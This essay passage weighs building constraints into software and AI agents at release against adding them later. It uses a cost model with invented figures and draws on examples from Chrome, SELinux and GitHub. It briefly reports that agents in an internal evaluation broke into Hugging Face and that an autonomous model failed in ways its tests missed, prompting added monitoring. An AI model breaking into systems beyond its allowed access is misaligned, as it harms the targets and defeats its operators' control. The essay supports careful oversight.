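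The agencies also want makers to remove insecure features from products already in use, "even if it means causing breaking changes." They concede that secure design may raise development costs and that the changes may affect customers' operations.

The main weakness of this approach is that the maker may guess wrong. Early versions of Chrome for Android blocked all autoplaying video. Websites responded with animated images and homemade video players, which used more data and battery power (Byers, 2017, *Blink principles of web compatibility*). Chrome eventually let silent video autoplay and required a tap only for sound. OpenClaw's messaging profile was also a cautious default that its developers had to abandon.

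The agencies answer that customers can loosen a default that doesn't suit them, and that makers should use customers' feedback to balance security against operations. This works only if customers can loosen one setting at a time. The Codex users who found the sandbox too strict turned it off altogether.

### Iterative deployment

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues for learning from use. The company says it used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in one sudden leap, so it at first withheld its early model GPT-2. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It calls releasing them step by step *iterative deployment* and says this also gives society time to adapt. It also says that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize," and that it may limit a risky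 model to trusted users or a restricted environment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account. Fortune (2025) reports his argument that it tips the company toward releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If Collingridge was right, such evidence tends to arrive after the time when acting would have been easy. While a company learns from millions of users, those users also come to depend on its models.

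*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI added safeguards to a model while its use was still limited and internal. The model, built to work alone for long periods, failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

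The case is good evidence that using a model reveals faults that testing misses. It is weaker evidence that a company can pause a public product, because only OpenAI's own staff lost access. Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't contain every harm, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face that same month were taking part in an internal evaluation.

Organizations can combine the two approaches. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and four other agencies co-wrote, recommends that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. It also recommends deploying agents in phases, giving them more access and autonomy as operators learn, and keeping the ability to return to an earlier version.

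The agencies illustrate the alternative with an invented procurement agent. An organization gives the agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid friction, and reviews these permissions only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the ability to change contracts and approve payments. If the organization had started with narrow permissions, it could have added more one at a time and would have had few to take away.

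### Comparing the costs

A rough calculation can show when waiting is worthwhile. Let *N* be the number of dependents, *q* the share of them who rely on the behavior that the constraint would forbid, and *c* the average cost of adapting. Let *H* be the harm expected before the constraint takes effect. Adding the constraint late then costs about

*N* × *q* × *c* + *H*

Building a constraint in from the start avoids these problems, but some customers will adopt the product later or not at all, and the maker may have to redesign the constraint if it turns out to be wrong.

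The numbers in this example are invented. The maker of an office agent considers a rule that would stop the agent from emailing addresses the office has not approved. The agent's customer base grows steadily, from 500 offices after six months to 20,000 after two years. One office in five relies on emails to unapproved addresses, and adapting to the rule would cost each of these offices $500. Criminals hijack an agent's email about once in every 100,000 months of use by one office, and each attack costs $50,000. The rule would prevent all these attacks.

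If the maker builds the rule in, it loses $150,000 to slower adoption. There is also a 50% chance that it has to spend $200,000 redesigning the rule, an expected cost of $100,000.

| | Built in at release | Added after six months | Added after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting (*N* × *q* × *c*) | $0 | $50,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected harm until then (*H*) | $0 | $750 | $93,000 |
| Slower adoption | $150,000 | $0 | $0 |
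| Expected redesign | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $250,000 | $50,750 | $2,093,000 |

Adding the rule after six months is cheapest and adding it after two years is most expensive, so iterative deployment seems to be favored as long as the maker acts early. But a maker that waits for an attack before adding the rule will almost certainly miss the six-month date, and will probably pay about 40 times as much. By the sixth month, offices have used the agent for a combined 1,500 months, so there is only about a 1.5% chance that any attack has happened. After two years the total is 186,000 months, and the chance is about 84%.

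A lower *q* can reverse the comparison at two years. If only 1.5% of offices relied on these emails, instead of 20%, adapting would cost $150,000 and the total would be $243,000, slightly less than building the rule in. The maker is unlikely to know *q* without measuring it. Copied templates can raise *q* over time, which the example ignores.

The totals combine the maker's costs with its customers' costs. The maker bears the cost of slower adoption, while its customers bear most of the cost of adapting later. A maker that considers only its own costs may therefore delay a rule even when building it in from the start would cost less overall.

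### Irreversible harm and unreachable dependents

Severe harm can make even a six-month delay too expensive. Suppose attacks are just as rare, but each one leaks records and costs people $50 million. The expected harm in the first six months rises from $750 to $750,000, three times the cost of building the rule in. The maker would still have a 98.5% chance of seeing no attack in those months, so the agent would probably seem safe.

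Irreversible harm also undermines the reason for waiting to add a constraint, which is to learn from mistakes and correct them. The maker can refund a stolen payment, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's address to criminals. If a single mistake could do irreparable damage, the maker should not give the agent that power until there is other evidence that it is safe.

Some dependents can't be reached, so notice doesn't help them, which is another reason to build a constraint in from the start. Byers observes that a substantial part of the web is unmaintained and will effectively never change. Other dependents can adapt only slowly. Ishii (2025), in *PSA*, describes the obstacles Chrome's developers met when they tried to remove an old database feature from WebView, the component that Android apps use to display web pages. They had to design a separate removal process, partly because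 Android's own procedures can take a very long time.

An average value of *c* can hide such cases. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 offices have setups that no current employee understands, and each would lose $20,000 if the emails stopped. These offices are only 0.5% of the total, but they would add $2 million, doubling the cost of adapting.

### Log-only mode

The maker can estimate *q* with *log-only mode*, in which a constraint records what it would have blocked but doesn't block it. Websites do this with Content Security Policy, a list of the places from which a page may load scripts, images and other material. The browser normally blocks anything from elsewhere, which limits the damage if an attacker plants a script. In report-only mode, it loads everything and reports each violation to the website, so before enforcing the policy, the site's owner can discover that it would break a forgotten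 payment form. A site can also enforce one policy while testing a stricter one in report-only mode.

SELinux, a security system for Linux, limits which files and services each program can use. Its permissive mode allows forbidden actions but logs them. The log can record more violations than blocking would, because a blocked program may stop at the first refusal. An administrator can also make a single program permissive and enforce the rules for the rest. Google introduced SELinux to Android in stages, starting with permissive mode in version 4.3. Version 4.4 enforced the rules for a few critical programs, and version 5.0 enforced them for all.

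The maker of the finance agent could log every email that the new rule would stop. The log has to run long enough to include rare jobs, because a 30-day log has only about a one-in-three chance of including a task that runs every 90 days.

The log would show which offices use the behavior, but not how much they need it. One office may ignore the suppliers' replies, while another can't pay its bills without them. The log also can't show what an agent would do when it is blocked. If it can't email a supplier, it might fill in the supplier's web form instead. The maker should therefore test real blocking on a few invented offices as well. Log-only mode protects nobody while it runs, so it should have an end date.

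### Usage counters in Chrome

Chrome's developers face the same problem on a much larger scale, because removing a feature can break websites they have never seen. Chromium's *UseCounter Wiki* describes their main tool, a counter that anonymously records whether each page a person loads uses a given feature. *Web Feature Deprecation* (Mirian, Bhagat and colleagues, 2019) reports that a feature generally became eligible for removal if fewer than 0.03% of page loads used it. Above that threshold, developers could still consider removal if fewer than 0.02% of popular websites used the feature.

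Even a small percentage of Chrome's page views affects many people. Byers puts the total at about 771 billion a month, so a change that seriously breaks 0.0001% of them frustrates somebody about every three seconds. Byers's examples also show that usage alone is a poor guide to how much damage a change does.

| Feature removed | Measured use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of pages loaded through the old FTP protocol | 0.0003% | No reported complaints |
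| A method of embedding images in drawings | More than 0.01% | Mostly missing icons, with no reported problems in at least the next three versions |
| A dialog box that paused the page until the user answered | Less than 0.006% | Severe trouble, especially in companies |
| Frames that displayed files from a browser's private storage | 0.0000008% | Some customers needed emergency help |

The dialog box caused so much trouble because some sites relied on the pause, which nothing else reproduced well. In the cost formula, *q* was small but *c* was large. The counters also underestimated *q* in companies, which often turn off usage reporting. An agent's maker could make the same mistake if its largest customers refuse to share their logs.

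The maker also has to decide what to count. If the finance agent takes 50 actions each morning and one of them is a letter to a supplier, such letters make up only 2% of its actions, even if every office depends on them. Counting offices instead of actions would give a better estimate of *q*.

Chrome's developers use the counts to plan a removal in two stages, according to Chrome for Developers' *Feature deprecation and removal in Chrome*. They first show warnings in web developers' tools, then turn the feature off by default. A website that needs more time can register for a *deprecation trial*, which temporarily turns the feature back on for that site. When Chrome 127 removed an old way of detecting changes to a page, sites could use a trial while they rewrote their code.

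The process can still fail. In 2017 Chrome stopped videos from playing with sound automatically, mainly to silence advertisements, but the change also broke web games. Mirian and colleagues report that Chrome had to postpone the change. Of the 117 removals they sorted by reason, 25 were for security. They argue that a serious security problem may justify removing a feature that more people use.

### Scheduled outages at GitHub

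Counters measure reliance but don't make anyone adapt. GitHub used short outages to reach people who had missed its warnings. It was going to stop programs from logging in with account passwords, which people often reuse and criminals can steal. They would need other credentials, such as access tokens, which a user can cancel one at a time.

GitHub made the change in two stages, first for its API and then for Git, the tool programmers use to fetch and upload code. The dates come from GitHub's *Token authentication requirements for API and Git operations* (2020) and *Token authentication requirements for Git operations* (2020).

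| | API | Git |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled outages | September 30 and October 28, 2020 | June 30 and July 28, 2021 |
| Final cutoff | November 13, 2020 | August 13, 2021 |

GitHub told Git users in July 2020 that it intended to stop accepting passwords, and that December it gave the exact date, eight months ahead. It also planned to email people who were still using passwords. During temporary outages before the cutoff, it rejected passwords so that a forgotten program would fail while its owner still had time to repair it. GitHub's *Git password authentication is shutting down* (2021) confirmed the original date a day before the cutoff.

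The outages reached some people who had missed the earlier notices. In the GitHub forum thread *Password "brownout"*, one user asks where GitHub had announced the outage and says the error message didn't mention that it was scheduled. The message was probably the best place to say so, since everyone affected would see it. GitHub's announcements don't include the number of failed logins, so readers can't tell from them how many people switched because of the outages.

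All four outages fell on Wednesdays, so a program that ran only on Mondays could have worked normally until the cutoff. GitHub's *Brownout Notice* (2021) describes a longer test for another outdated login method. The test's third and last outage came four weeks before GitHub removed the method and lasted 48 hours, which would catch any daily job but not every weekly one.

An agent has to fail safely during an outage. If the finance agent's maker turns off outside email for a morning, the agent should still finish the payment list and mark the letters it could not send. Otherwise, it could send half a list to the bank during the rehearsal.

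### A plan for restricting one permission

The maker can combine these techniques into a plan for the rule about unapproved addresses. The maker has 20,000 customers and sees no sign of an attack in progress.

1. Measure reliance. The maker runs the rule in log-only mode for at least a full quarter and counts the offices it would affect. It fixes false positives, then asks a sample of the other affected offices which work would stop. Some of them may need a replacement before the rule can take effect, such as a list of suppliers that an office can approve all at once.

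2. Announce a firm date. The notice should name the emails that will stop, the reason and the replacement. In Kim's study, most developers missed a 60-day deadline, and far fewer missed one set a year ahead. In the invented example, each month of notice adds $10,000 in expected harm. Six months would add $60,000, which is worthwhile if it cuts the $2 million cost of adapting by more than 3%.

3. Warn people inside the agent's responses. The finance agent could write at the top of the payment list that it will stop emailing four named suppliers on March 1 unless somebody approves their addresses. Offices that the rule won't affect should not see a warning. Jägenstedt (2014), in *Criteria for deprecation vs. removal*, cautioned Chrome's developers that people stop taking warnings seriously when there are too many.

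4. Apply the rule to new users. This keeps the number of dependents from growing while existing customers adapt. It also tests the rule on people who have no old routine to lose. The maker should identify new customers by the date they joined, to avoid OpenClaw's mistake of treating some existing users as new. A version gate would let customers choose when to move, but the gate needs a deadline too.

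5. Grant exemptions that expire. An office that can't adapt in time could keep writing to certain suppliers for three more months, but not to every address. Each exemption should have a named owner and an end date that both sides can see. The maker should also watch exempt agents more closely, since they keep the power that worried it.

6. Enforce the rule. The maker first schedules two short outages on different weekdays, including one at the end of a month. It then turns the rule on for a small share of customers and keeps a way to turn it off remotely. Chrome's developers learned the value of this when a new feature broke a popular business application and they had to rush out another release. West, who describes Chrome's restriction of cookies sent between websites, also recommends starting with a small percentage of users. That change reached everyone in August 2020, almost a year after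 its first target date, and he lists holidays and pandemics among the bad times to schedule one.

7. Hear appeals. Each refusal should name the rule and link to a person who can grant an exemption or correct a false positive. Appeals should open with the first trial, because early complaints are valuable. Byers warns that if even one or two people report a problem before a Chrome change reaches the public, developers should expect about 100 times as much trouble afterward. A lack of early complaints proves much less, since companies rarely use test versions.

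A maker that finds almost no reliance in the first step can shorten the remaining steps. Deliberately varying the agent's behavior before release might have prevented some reliance, but doing so at this stage would only add another disruption.

### When an emergency justifies skipping steps

Giving notice makes sense only if the harm is small while people adapt. Suppose criminals learn to hijack the agent's email and begin attacking one office in 1,000 each month. With 20,000 offices and a loss of $50,000 per attack, the harm is $1 million a month. Immediate enforcement might double the cost of adapting from $2 million to $4 million, but six months' notice would allow another $6 million in harm, so the maker should block the emails at once.

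Chrome's developers follow a similar principle. Byers writes that stopping serious, active exploitation of a flaw may outweigh most other considerations. Criminals were using one way of opening pages to imitate real websites, so the developers blocked it, even though it accounted for 0.05% of all page navigations, a level of use they would normally consider high.

An emergency can exist before any attack has started. If the maker has good evidence that an irreversible harm could happen soon, it makes no sense to wait for the first victim. A general worry that somebody might eventually misuse a power doesn't count as an emergency, because treating it as one would justify skipping notice for almost any constraint.

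Even in an emergency, the maker can choose the narrowest block that stops the attack. For example, it might hold emails to unfamiliar addresses until a clerk releases the harmless ones, instead of disabling email altogether. It should tell customers the same day what it has blocked and where to appeal, leaving out any details that would help the attackers.

The maker can then complete the steps it skipped. The queue shows which offices relied on the emails, and the maker can offer them temporary exemptions once it can do so safely. It should also set a date for reviewing the emergency rule, after which the rule lapses unless the maker publishes a reason to keep it.
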